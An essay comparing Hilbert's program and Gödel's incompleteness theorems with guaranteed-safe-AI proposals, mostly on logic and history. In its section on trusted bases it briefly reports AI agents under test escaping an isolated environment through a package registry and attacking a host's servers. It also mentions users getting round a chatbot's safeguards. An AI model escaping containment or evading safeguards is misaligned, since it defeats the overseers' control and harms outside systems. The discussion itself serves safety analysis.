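# What the collapse of Hilbert's program suggests about provably safe AI

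## What Hilbert's program and guaranteed safe AI each set out to prove

Hilbert's program was a plan from the early 1920s to put all of mathematics on a secure footing. The German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) wanted to write mathematics in a precise symbolic language and then prove, using only the most elementary reasoning, that no contradiction could ever arise in it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published theorems showing that this could not work as Hilbert had planned it. Guaranteed safe AI is a much more recent family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Both projects were meant to provide proof where people had only had confidence, and people who doubt guaranteed safe AI often point to what happened to Hilbert's program. Whether the comparison is justified depends on what each project was meant to prove and what it assumed.

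### A formal system and its proofs

A formal system is a precise language together with axioms, which are the statements one may start from, and rules for getting new statements out of old ones. A very small one will do as an example. Its language has the symbol 0, the letter S, which means "the number after", and the plus sign, so that S0 stands for one and SS0 for two. A statement is an equation between two such expressions, or the denial of an equation, written with ≠. There are two axioms, in which x and y stand for any expression:

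- Axiom 1: x + 0 = x
- Axiom 2: x + Sy = S(x + y)

The only rule is that one may replace an expression by another if an earlier line equates the two. That is enough to derive that one plus one is two:

1. S0 + 0 = S0 (axiom 1, with S0 for x)
2. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) (axiom 2, with S0 for x and 0 for y)
3. S0 + S0 = SS0 (line 2, with S0 in place of S0 + 0, as line 1 allows)

Someone who doesn't understand numbers could check this derivation, and so could a machine, because it only requires comparing strings of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system must have a mechanical way to tell whether a line is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks proofs in serious mathematics this way. Its small kernel only checks proofs, while other, more elaborate parts search for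 them, so a bug in the search parts cannot by itself get a bad proof accepted.

A certificate is a mathematical object that implies some property and is easier to check than to find. A formal proof is the standard example. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares a certificate to a receipt, "quick to check, possibly endless to find".

Logicians ask several things of a formal system. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The little system passes this test for a dull reason, namely that it has no means of proving anything with ≠ in it. Consistency matters because a single contradiction, in ordinary logic, lets one derive every statement whatever, and a system that proves everything is evidence for nothing. Soundness is the stronger demand that whatever the system proves is true. Suppose somebody adds 0 = S0 as a third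 axiom. There is still no contradiction, since there is still no way to derive a ≠, but the system now proves falsehoods. It is consistent and unsound. (People also call a checking program sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs. A sound checker can sit on top of an unsound set of axioms, and the other way round.)

A system is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. The two-axiom system is incomplete because it cannot refute S0 + S0 = S0. We can make it complete by replacing the false axiom with Sx ≠ 0 and allowing two more moves on any line with ≠: writing an S in front of both sides, and exchanging the sides. Now S0 ≠ 0 yields SS0 ≠ S0, and line 3 above turns that into S0 + S0 ≠ S0. The same method settles every statement in the language. The question "does the system prove this?" is therefore decidable here, meaning that one algorithm answers it correctly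 in every case. The algorithm works out both sides and compares them.

A 1929 result showed that arithmetic still has a complete and decidable theory when its language includes "for every number" and addition is the only operation. When multiplication is added, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies, and no consistent formal system for arithmetic is complete.

We can prove that the mended system is consistent by counting the letter S on each side of a line. The two counts are equal in axioms 1 and 2 and unequal in the axiom Sx ≠ 0. Every rule preserves this pattern, so every equation the system proves has equal counts and every denial has unequal ones. No derivation can therefore end in an equation that another derivation denies. This proof only requires counting letters in finite strings, whereas checking every derivation would be impossible because there are infinitely many.

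### The two promises

Hilbert promised a proof of roughly that kind for all of mathematics. Under the plan he set out in 1921, as Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes it, mathematicians would first formalize classical mathematics in axiomatic systems and then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" means. By this Hilbert meant reasoning only about concrete finite objects. His standard examples were strings of strokes such as 11 and 111, and anyone can see that joining these two gives the same string in either order. Formulas and proofs are also finite strings of signs, so the same reasoning ought to apply to them, even when the formulas concern infinite sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert regarded this elementary number theory as a privileged part of mathematics whose special certainty would justify the rest. He expected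 the result to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all".

The AI proposals respond to the limits of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can find dangerous behavior in a system but cannot show that none is left. OpenAI and its testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper instead proposes a quantitative guarantee. The strongest kind is a proof that the AI system will meet a specification on all inputs, relative to a world model. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment and serves as the premise of the proof. A verifier produces or checks the evidence that the system meets the specification relative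 to the world model. Weaker guarantees also qualify, such as a reliable upper bound on the probability that the system will violate its specification.

Such a proof has to cover more situations than anyone could check one at a time, and it does so in the same way as the letter-counting argument. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that no single step of the program destroys, and that excludes the forbidden event. For an elevator controller, the invariant might be that the doors are shut or the car is standing still. If that is true when the power comes on, and no step of the program can make it false, then the car never moves with its doors open, for any sequence of button presses.

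Consistency and safety have the same logical form. A system of axioms is consistent if no derivation reaches a contradiction, and a program is safe if no run reaches a violation. A single counterexample refutes either claim, but no finite number of trials without one proves it. This similarity probably explains much of the appeal of comparing the two projects.

### What a proof takes for granted

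A bakery prints "no nuts" on a packet of biscuits after a clerk checks the recipe against a list of nuts. Even if the clerk makes no mistakes, the label will mislead customers if the list omits peanuts because botanists class them as legumes, or if someone baked the batch on a tray that had just held almonds. The label's trusted base is everything that must be right, without anyone having proved it, for the label to mean what customers think it means. It includes the accuracy of the list, the cleanliness of the tray and the clerk's eyesight.

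Mathematical proofs of safety have a trusted base too. Kang and Kim divide it into four parts, beginning with the program that checks the proof. In Lean, this program is the kernel, which is kept small so that people can trust it. Even so, on 28 July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that had let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted, and with it a proof of any theorem.

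The axioms must also be consistent. If a system proves that no input ever makes a certain program misbehave, but the claim is false, then some input makes the program misbehave after a finite number of steps. Any system with basic arithmetic can reproduce that run as a proof, so the system would prove both the safety claim and its negation. Therefore, if the axioms are consistent, the safety claim is true, at least of the program as the mathematics describes it. Every proof of this sort thus depends on the consistency that Hilbert wanted to prove. Kang and Kim do not find that alarming, since it is one assumption shared by all the proofs in a system, and logicians have studied it for a century.

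According to its reference manual, the Lean software can check a proof of a statement, but not whether the statement is the intended one. Similarly, a specification of "no escape" may fail to capture what its writers meant by escape.

Finally, the mathematical model has to match the system people actually run. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through a package registry, a component meant only for fetching software. The earlier tests were based on the assumption that the registry could only fetch packages, but it could also be made to send requests of its own. No one had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim observe that a safety proof based on that assumption would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

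### The popular analogy and where it first slips

In the popular analogy, Hilbert wanted a proof that mathematics can be trusted. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. An advanced AI system can do arithmetic and much more so, on this view, Gödel's result also rules out a proof that such a system is trustworthy.

*David Hilbert*, an entry in the You On AI Field Guide, a popular website, makes almost exactly this argument. It applies Gödel's second theorem to every proposal for a self-certifying, provably aligned AI, and concludes that engineers who hope AI will verify its own alignment "are making Hilbert's error". More academic versions tend to use Gödel's theorems without discussing Hilbert. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines the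 theorems with related results about programs and argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the first incompleteness theorem to the guardrails meant to block undesirable prompts. The earlier *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer, 2018) makes a related argument against the whole field, which it accuses of holding on to Hilbert's program as dogma.

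These arguments vary in ambition, and the more careful ones do not rule out proofs about particular systems. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may be hopelessly long. Kang and Kim call it a "misreading" to conclude that nobody can prove a particular program safe because there is no general procedure for all programs.

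A simpler difficulty is that the two programs promise different things. Hilbert wanted to secure mathematics using only its safest part, so that nobody would have to trust anything more doubtful than reasoning about strings of strokes. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a guarantee that is explicitly relative to a world model, and they require the model to cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Whoever builds the model must meet that requirement, since the proof does not establish it. The verifier relies on axioms from ordinary mathematics, as engineers always have, and does not have to prove them consistent.

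Gödel's second theorem concerns whether a system can prove its own consistency, so it counts against an AI that audits its own trustworthiness, which is the Field Guide's target. It does not count in the same way against a separate verifier whose certificate outsiders can check. But the AI proposals have a weakness that Hilbert's plan did not. Their world model can be false, and no theorem will reveal the error, so someone has to compare the model with the world.

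Because the promises and assumptions vary so much, a fair comparison requires asking the same four questions about each project: what its proponents promised, what the proof rested on, what failed and why, and what remained useful. The reason for a failure matters because a theorem can put an aim out of reach for good, whereas a lack of resources may only delay it for a few decades. It may also not be possible to define a concept such as harm adequately, in which case a flawless proof would prove the wrong thing. Or a method may work, but people may not agree to use it in time. Only failure because of a theorem would repeat what happened to Hilbert's program, which Zach still credits with "many partial successes" and with important advances in logic, both in Hilbert's time and since.

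## Hilbert's program in Göttingen, 1917 to 1930

Hilbert asked for a consistency proof long before he had a method for finding one. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900, he presented a list of open problems, the second of which was to prove that the axioms of arithmetic, including the arithmetic of the real numbers, never lead to a contradiction. He also said that mathematicians could settle every mathematical question in a finite number of logical steps. Glasman (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, reads the two claims as a joint defense of mathematics, meaning that mathematicians could answer every question and that what they already knew would be safe.

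### From Russell's paradox to the Hamburg talks

In 1902 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the logical system from which the German logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic. Frege's axioms allowed all things that share a property to be collected into a set. Russell chose the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. If the set of all such sets is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Mathematicians were by then using infinite sets freely, so the problem affected much more than Frege's system. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo, who taught in Göttingen, published axioms for set theory that blocked the known paradoxes, but he acknowledged that they still needed a consistency proof.

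Hilbert had sketched such a proof for a tiny system in 1904. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré objected that it was circular because it relied on induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Hilbert also lacked a symbolic logic strong enough for serious mathematics. *Principia Mathematica*, which Alfred North Whitehead and Russell published between 1910 and 1913, supplied one. It was the first large formalization of mathematics, and it was written to support logicism, the view that mathematics can be derived from logic alone. The book became known in Göttingen around 1914, and in 1917 Hilbert thought it had essentially solved the consistency problem.

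By 1920 Hilbert had changed his mind because of one of the axioms of *Principia*. The book sorts properties into levels, so that a definition that mentions all properties of one level produces a property of a higher level. Analysis, the theory of real numbers and limits, constantly requires treating such properties as if they were on the lower level. Russell therefore assumed that each of them has an equivalent there, though he could not exhibit it, and called this assumption the axiom of reducibility. Hilbert told his students that it was an assumption and not a law of logic, and that the reduction of set theory to logic "maybe cannot be achieved at all", according to lecture notes quoted in *The Practice of Finitism* (Zach 2001). If the axioms of mathematics are assumptions, somebody has to show that they do not contradict one another.

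Meanwhile Hilbert was losing allies. His former student Hermann Weyl had adopted intuitionism, the doctrine of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Intuitionists hold that mathematical objects are mental constructions, and that one may say a number exists only if one can construct it. Hilbert gave an example of the dispute in his lectures. Given a number a, is there a number b for which a⁵ + ab³ + 7 is prime? A search may find one, but an unsuccessful search proves nothing. Most mathematicians would still say that such a b either exists or does not, and would use that in a proof. Brouwer would not allow this until somebody had a method for deciding the question. Hilbert replied that mathematicians could not wait for such a method, because the restriction would hamper the free practice of science.

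In a 1920 address in Hamburg, Weyl described the paradoxes as symptoms of an "inner instability of the foundations". Hilbert answered him there in the summer of 1921 with three talks presenting his mature program. Franks (2005), in *David Hilbert's Naturalism*, points out that Hilbert complained that Weyl's philosophical principle "blocks the path to analysis" but did not try to refute it. Hilbert also said that all mathematical experience supported consistency. On Franks's reading, Hilbert had no real doubts about consistency and wanted mathematics to stand without the support of any philosophy, so that no philosophy could threaten it. Weyl also remembered a more political motive. Zach (2001), in *Hilbert's Finitism*, quotes his 1944 recollection that Hilbert was "alarmed by signs of wavering loyalty" among mathematicians. Both accounts can be true, and the political motive may help explain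 why Hilbert later announced results so early.

### Real statements, ideal statements and the epsilon term

Hilbert's finitary reasoning covered the handling of strings of signs, calculation by fixed rules, and any search with a known end. The claim that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, where p! is the product of all numbers up to p, is finitary because it only abbreviates a finite list of alternatives. A general law such as 1 + n = n + 1 is also finitary if it is read as a claim about whatever number someone names. Denying the law means claiming that some number breaks it, which is not finitary because nobody can check every number. Zach observes that the consistency of a formal system is a general law of this kind, about derivations rather than numbers.

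In Hilbert's terminology, real statements are those that a finitary calculation can settle, such as 7 + 5 = 12, and ideal statements contain an unrestricted "for all" or "there is". Hilbert wanted to keep the ideal statements as tools, so he had to show, by finitary reasoning alone, that they never lead to a false real statement. Glasman notes that the intuitionists questioned how convincing such a proof would be even if he found one.

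His device for the purpose was the epsilon term. If A(x) says that x has some property, then εx A(x) stands for a thing that has the property, provided that anything does. Otherwise it may stand for anything at all. One axiom governs it:

A(t) → A(εx A(x))

The arrow means "if … then", and t is any term. The axiom says that if t has the property A, so does the thing that the epsilon term stands for. "There is an x with A(x)" then becomes A(εx A(x)). "Every x has A" becomes A(εx ¬A(x)), where ¬ means "not", because if even the best candidate for a counterexample has the property, everything has it. Hilbert taught this version with the example that if Aristides, an Athenian statesman famous for his honesty, is corrupt, then everybody is.

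In arithmetic, Hilbert also required the epsilon term to stand for the least number with the property. The axiom for this is A(t) → εx A(x) < t + 1, and it takes the place of induction.

### The proof for one epsilon term

*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026) explains how Hilbert dealt with the simplest case. Suppose a derivation ends in 0 ≠ 0 and contains only one epsilon term, such as εx (10 < x × x), or e for short, which stands for the least number whose square is greater than 10. (An inconsistent system proves everything, so ruling out this one last line is enough to prove consistency.) Apart from ordinary axioms of logic and arithmetic, the derivation might use the three instances of the epsilon axioms in the left column.

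| Axiom instance | With 0 for e | With 4 for e |
|---|---|---|
| 10 < 5 × 5 → 10 < e × e | 10 < 25 → 10 < 0: false | 10 < 25 → 10 < 16: true |
| 10 < (e + 2) × (e + 2) → 10 < e × e | 10 < 4 → 10 < 0: true | 10 < 36 → 10 < 16: true |
| 10 < 4 × 4 → e < 5 | 10 < 16 → 0 < 5: true | 10 < 16 → 4 < 5: true |

The first step is to replace e with 0 throughout the derivation. Ordinary axioms remain true; for example, e + 0 = e becomes 0 + 0 = 0. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the second and third instances are also true, but the first is false.

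But the false instance shows that 5 has the property and 0 does not, so the least number with the property lies between 1 and 5. Trying these numbers in order gives 4. We then go back to the original derivation and replace e with 4 throughout, which makes all three instances true. Using 5 would not have worked, because the third instance would have ended in 5 < 5.

Every axiom in the derivation is now a true statement about particular numbers. The only rule of inference takes two lines, A and A → B, and produces B, so it cannot lead from true lines to a false one. The last line must therefore be true. But the last line contained no e, so it is still 0 ≠ 0, which is false. Hence nobody can produce such a derivation.

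The argument does not depend on the number 10 or on these three instances. With a single epsilon term, either 0 makes every instance true, or a false instance gives a number that has the property, and a search below that number finds the least one. Every step is finitary. With a little more work, the same replacement shows that any real statement derivable with the term is also derivable without it.

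### Why nested terms are hard

A nontrivial derivation contains many epsilon terms, and correcting the value of one can make another wrong. For example, let d be the least number greater than e + e. If e is 0, d should be 1, but if e changes to 4, d must change to 9. Settling e first avoids this problem. But in a term such as εx A(x, εz B(x, z)), the inner term depends on x, so it needs a value for each number x might be, and any of these values may turn out to be wrong. When an inner value changes, a number that seemed to have the outer property may no longer have it. The procedure then has to drop that guess, along with any others that depended on it, and redo part of the work.

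A consistency proof of this kind therefore needs a second part, a proof that the corrections always end. Counting down the remaining epsilon terms does not work, because their number may rise along the way. Wilhelm Ackermann, a doctoral student of Hilbert's, solved a similar problem about the calculation of functions by using sequences of numbers. He explained the idea with pairs of natural numbers, such as (2, 5). Each step either lowers the second number, or lowers the first and replaces the second with any number. For example, (2, 5) can become (2, 4) and then (1, 1000). The first number can fall only twice, and while it stays the same the second can only go down, so the pair must eventually reach (0, 0).

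Ackermann's actual proof used much more elaborate orderings, equivalent to orderings of infinite numbers, but he insisted that his use of them involved nothing infinite. There is no record of Hilbert or Bernays objecting. Hilbert had described the objects of finitary reasoning in detail but said much less about which methods of proof it allowed. Zach argues in *The Practice of Finitism* that Hilbert's school was more liberal in practice than its philosophy suggests.

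### The proofs of 1924 to 1928

In notes for his lectures of 1922–23, Hilbert divided his program into eight stages, from elementary logic through number theory to analysis and set theory. He wanted a consistency proof for each stage before work on the next began. He and his assistant Paul Bernays had completed the first stage in 1917–18. In his 1924 dissertation, Ackermann tried to extend the consistency proofs as far as analysis.

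Ackermann's attempt to prove analysis consistent did not succeed. In a footnote added to the printer's proofs, he restricted the formation of epsilon terms, which left a system considerably weaker than ordinary analysis. Zach calls his argument that the corrections come to an end "opaque", and no correct argument for the part about functions was possible with the methods he had. The preliminary proof, for a system without epsilon terms, was much better. Hilbert nevertheless wrote in a letter of recommendation that Ackermann had shown "in the most general case" that the use of "all" and "there is" is free from contradiction.

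John von Neumann, who was visiting Göttingen, produced a corrected proof in 1925. It was sound but did not cover induction, and a system without induction is much weaker than ordinary arithmetic. Ackermann then used some of von Neumann's ideas in a second proof, which was meant to include induction. He explained it to Bernays but never published it. In April 1927 Bernays wrote to him that he had thought the proof through and believed it was correct. Bernays had evidently studied it closely, because his letter also gave an example in which the procedure would run forever if it kept certain old guesses, and an improved estimate of the number of steps.

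Hilbert told the International Congress in Bologna in 1928 that Ackermann and von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. For analysis, he said, all that remained was to prove "an elementary finiteness theorem that is purely arithmetical". Such a theorem would establish that the corrections stop, which was the hard part. In 1926 Ackermann had told Bernays that he could reduce the problem for analysis to a statement about numbers, but that this statement seemed as hard to prove as the original problem. Hilbert probably had the same statement, or one much like it, in mind when he said that only an elementary theorem remained to be proved.

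### A small school and its main opponent

Very few people worked on these proofs. Hilbert set the direction, and his younger colleagues did most of the technical work. Bernays, who became his assistant in 1917, wrote up the lecture courses, gave some of the lectures and corrected errors. Zach's *Hilbert's Finitism* uses unpublished material to argue that Bernays contributed much more to the school's logic than people commonly acknowledge. Ackermann became a high school teacher in 1927 and continued his research. Hilbert was in his sixties and had been suffering from pernicious anemia since about 1925.

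Brouwer was the school's most determined critic. He and Hilbert had been on good terms, and in 1919 Hilbert offered him a chair in Göttingen. Their relations soured in the 1920s, when Brouwer began to campaign for intuitionism. In 1927 he remarked that Hilbert's side, known as the formalists, had so far secured nothing. Glasman considers this correct by the formalists' own standard, because they had said mathematics needed a consistency proof, and they did not have one.

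The quarrel came to a head over the *Mathematische Annalen*, the leading mathematical journal of the time, where Brouwer was an editor. In October 1928 Hilbert wrote to Albert Einstein, a fellow chief editor, for permission to dismiss Brouwer. The letters, which van Dalen published and analyzed in *The War of the Frogs and the Mice*, give several reasons. Brouwer had campaigned for German mathematicians to boycott the Bologna congress, and Hilbert felt insulted by his circular. Hilbert also thought Brouwer was too hostile to foreign colleagues, and he wanted the journal to stay based in Göttingen. Constantin Carathéodory, another chief editor, told Einstein that Hilbert believed he did not have long to live and feared what Brouwer would do to the journal after his death.

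Einstein refused to sign and made fun of the affair, but Richard Courant and Harald Bohr assured the managing editor, Otto Blumenthal, that they were "wholly on Hilbert's side" and ready to act if necessary. When a law professor advised that Brouwer's dismissal would probably not hold up in court, Hilbert's supporters arranged for the entire board to step down. A smaller board without Brouwer replaced it at the end of December. *The birth and youth of Compositio Mathematica* (van Dalen and Remmert, 2006) recounts how he later founded a rival journal.

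It is unclear how much of this was about mathematics. Blumenthal denied that the scientific disagreement played any part, but Brouwer listed it among the causes of Hilbert's anger. The essay *Brouwer and Hausdorff on Reassessing the Foundations Crisis* treats the intellectual issues as marginal and the struggle over the journal as central. That may go too far, since Weyl and Hilbert did disagree about which proofs to accept. Whatever the motives, Brouwer largely withdrew from the debate, and the intuitionists stopped pressing their attack.

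### How the school came to trust a faulty proof

In September 1930 Gödel announced the first of his incompleteness theorems in Königsberg. The next day, in the same city, Hilbert told an audience, "We must know. We shall know." Nobody found the flaw in Ackermann's second proof until Gödel's results implied that there was one. On 10 March 1931 von Neumann sent Bernays, who had believed the proof for four years, an example in which the number of corrections depended on the particular numbers that the procedure tried. The argument that the procedure stops therefore had a gap, because no estimate based only on how the epsilon terms were nested could work.

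The dates do not support the idea that the school went wrong because it had silenced its critic, Brouwer. Bernays approved the proof in 1927 and Hilbert announced the result in the summer of 1928, before anyone had tried to remove Brouwer from the journal. In any case, Brouwer questioned the value of consistency proofs in general, and there is no sign that he had examined this one. Von Neumann, who found the gap, belonged to Hilbert's circle.

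A more likely cause is that few people checked the work and all of them expected it to succeed. Hilbert supervised Ackermann's dissertation, approved it and was an editor of the journal that published it. The second proof never appeared in print, so hardly anyone outside the group could study it. They had also learned from experience to be relaxed about gaps. In their lecture course of 1922–23, Hilbert and Bernays had correctly claimed, without proof, that a certain kind of calculation always ends. Bernays had needed only two pages to repair a slip in the previous year's course. Nobody had found a contradiction in arithmetic, so the group had no reason to doubt the conclusion, and a bad argument for a true conclusion can go unnoticed for a long time.

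The consistency proofs were also written in ordinary German prose. Hilbert wanted to turn mathematics into formulas that anyone could check line by line, but his school did not do this for its own proofs about those formulas. Trust in these proofs therefore depended partly on the judgment of a few experts following a complicated procedure in their heads. Writing the argument out in full would have exposed the missing step, but it would have been enormously laborious without computers. In April 1931, Bernays wrote to Gödel that he had repeatedly gone through Ackermann's proof and found it correct. He now accepted that it could not be carried out inside the formal system for arithmetic, but he could not see which step prevented this.

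## Gödel's theorems and which of Hilbert's aims they ended

Gödel announced at a conference in Königsberg that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. He had discovered this while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, which was the Hilbert school's goal. Von Neumann was in the audience and saw at once that the result mattered for that goal. Shortly after the conference, he wrote to Gödel that, as a corollary, such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had meanwhile found the same corollary, and he announced it in an abstract in October 1930.

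Von Neumann and Gödel disagreed about what the theorems meant for Hilbert's program. Von Neumann was certain that the system of *Principia Mathematica* could reproduce every finitary argument. If so, there could be no finitary proof of the system's consistency, because the system could reproduce that proof, which the corollary rules out. Gödel's paper expressly left open that some finitary methods might be beyond the system. After studying the paper in January 1931, Bernays wrote to Gödel that the conclusion followed if one shared von Neumann's certainty, but that he, like Gödel, regarded the matter "in no way as settled" (quoted by Zach). Hilbert, who was no longer active in the field, denied in print in 1934 that Gödel had refuted his program.

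### How a sentence can refer to its own proof

Hilbert had insisted that formulas and proofs are finite strings of signs, and Gödel's method starts by numbering these strings. One such numbering assigns 1 to the sign 0, 2 to S and 3 to =. It codes a string by raising the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, in order, to the numbers of its signs and multiplying the results. The formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. A number has only one factorization into primes, so the formula can be recovered from 270. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method turns the list of their codes into a single number.

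We can now calculate whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula. Gödel showed that a system S with basic arithmetic can express this relation and decides each particular case correctly. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in S". This sentence is about numbers and their factors, and it is true exactly when S proves A.

The remaining ingredient is self-reference. Some formulas have a gap in them, such as "x is even". Each has a code, and one can put this code into the formula's own gap. If the code of "x is even" were 1,234, the result would be the sentence "1,234 is even". This operation is also a calculation on numbers, so S can describe it. Now consider this formula:

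S does not prove the sentence that results from putting x into the gap of the formula with code x.

This formula also has a code, say n. Let G be the sentence we get by putting n into the formula's gap. G then states that S does not prove the sentence we get by putting n into the gap of the formula with code n. That sentence is G itself, so G is true if and only if S does not prove it, and S can prove that G is equivalent to ¬□G.

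Suppose that S proves G. Some number codes the proof, and S can confirm this by calculation, so S proves □G. But S also proves ¬□G, which is equivalent to G, so S is inconsistent. Hence, if S is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G states that S does not prove G, G is then true.

Suppose instead that S proves ¬G. It then proves that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. This is not a contradiction, so Gödel had to assume separately that S does not behave this way. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough. The result, that S can neither prove nor disprove some sentence, is the first incompleteness theorem. Adding G to the axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind.

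### From the first theorem to the second

The argument that a consistent S does not prove G is elementary reasoning about numbers. If S can carry out this argument, then S proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent S cannot do.

Logicians have since worked out what S must be able to do for this to succeed. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists three derivability conditions, which have to hold for all sentences A and B:

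- D1: if S proves A, then S proves □A.
- D2: S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: S proves □A → □□A.

D1 means that S can confirm any proof that exists. D2 means that S knows that its proofs can be chained together, and D3 that S can prove D1 about itself. The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses that S is consistent. S can now derive the following lines:

1. G → ¬□G (from the construction of G)
2. □G → □¬□G (from line 1, by D1 and D2)
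3. □G → □□G (by D3)
4. □G → □(0 = 1) (from lines 2 and 3, because a contradiction implies everything)
5. ¬□(0 = 1) → ¬□G (line 4 turned round)
6. ¬□(0 = 1) → G (from line 5, because ¬□G implies G)

Line 6 is the second incompleteness theorem, by which S does not prove ¬□(0 = 1) if S is consistent. The three conditions hold for the usual systems of arithmetic and set theory, but Grobner notes that they may fail, D3 in particular, in very weak systems.

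Martin Löb found a more general theorem in 1955. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) states it for any system S that meets the three conditions: if S proves □A → A, then S proves A. S can therefore prove □A → A only for statements A that it proves anyway. Proving it for every A would amount to S proving that its own proofs can be trusted.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. Since S refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in S to ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses the consistency of S. If S proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

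Conversely, the second theorem implies that if S proves □A → A, then S proves A. Suppose S proves □A → A, and add ¬A to its axioms. The enlarged system proves ¬□A, which means that S does not prove A, and hence that adding ¬A to S causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent. This means ¬A contradicts the axioms of S, so S proves A.

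### Church, Turing and the decision problem

In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann called the decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a procedure that determines whether any given formula of elementary logic is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. They left open whether every valid formula has a proof, and Gödel showed in a 1930 paper that it does. (Logicians call this the completeness of logic, in a different sense from the completeness of arithmetic.) A search through all possible proofs in order will therefore eventually find one for any valid formula. If the formula is not valid, the search may go on forever, with no obvious point at which to give up.

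*Hilbert's Program Revisited* (Raatikainen, 2003) argues that Hilbert and most of his collaborators expected a positive solution to the decision problem. A negative solution could not be proved in the 1920s because nobody had defined what a procedure is in general. In 1936 Alonzo Church defined procedures using a calculus of functions, and Alan Turing defined them using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions are equivalent, and under either one, no procedure solves the decision problem.

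The modern version of Turing's argument supposes that a program H could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own code as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When we run D on its own code, it halts only if H output that it would not, and loops only if H output that it would halt. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

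For every program and input, one can write a logical formula that describes the steps of the computation and is valid exactly when the computation halts. A procedure that decides whether any given logical formula is valid could therefore also decide whether any given program halts on a given input.

This also gives another way to prove Gödel's first theorem. If a sound system could prove or refute every statement of the form "this program halts on this input", we could settle any such question by searching through the system's proofs until we found a proof or a refutation. So incompleteness doesn't depend on anything peculiar about the sentence G.

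### What happened to each aim

Hilbert wanted mathematicians to formalize the mathematics they already had, and none of these theorems prevents that. The theorems do rule out a single system, fixed in advance, that settles every question mathematicians may later ask.

Gödel's first theorem ended Hilbert's aim of completeness. Hilbert believed that the usual axioms of arithmetic and of analysis settled every question in their languages, and the theorem shows that they do not. It applies to any system that is consistent, has axioms a machine can recognize, and contains enough arithmetic. All three conditions are necessary. For example, an inconsistent system is complete because it proves everything. A system that took all the truths of arithmetic as axioms would also be complete, but no machine could recognize its axioms.

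The elementary theory of the real numbers does not meet the third condition, because its language cannot single out the whole numbers, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Alfred Tarski showed that this theory is complete and decidable, even though it includes both addition and multiplication. According to Raatikainen, later work by Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson implies that it also has a finitary consistency proof, which means that it meets all of Hilbert's aims.

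Church and Turing's result ended the hope of a general decision procedure for logic or arithmetic. It rules out a single procedure for all formulas, but not procedures for restricted classes of formulas. Bernays, Ackermann and others in Hilbert's circle had found several such procedures in the 1920s.

The second theorem is the one that counts against a finitary consistency proof. It requires the conditions of the first theorem and the derivability conditions, and consistency must be expressed in the standard way. A finitary proof that S is consistent would use only very elementary reasoning. If S can reproduce this reasoning, as von Neumann assumed, then S proves ¬□(0 = 1), the sentence that expresses its own consistency. By the second theorem, this is impossible unless S is inconsistent.

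With that assumption, Kripke (2021) refutes Hilbert's approach without Gödel's sentence in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*. The method of replacing epsilon terms by numbers would have shown much more than consistency. Given a proof that for every x there is a y with some checkable property, it would have found such a y for each x. Kripke shows that S cannot prove that this always works, because the claim would apply to itself.

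The following function f shows the clash. If p codes a proof of a statement of this kind, let f(p) be one more than the number the method finds from that proof when x is p. Otherwise, let f(p) be 0. If S could prove that the method always succeeds, S could also prove that for every p there is a number f(p). Let q be the code of this proof. When x is q, the method must find f(q) from this proof, but f(q) is by definition one more than the number it finds.

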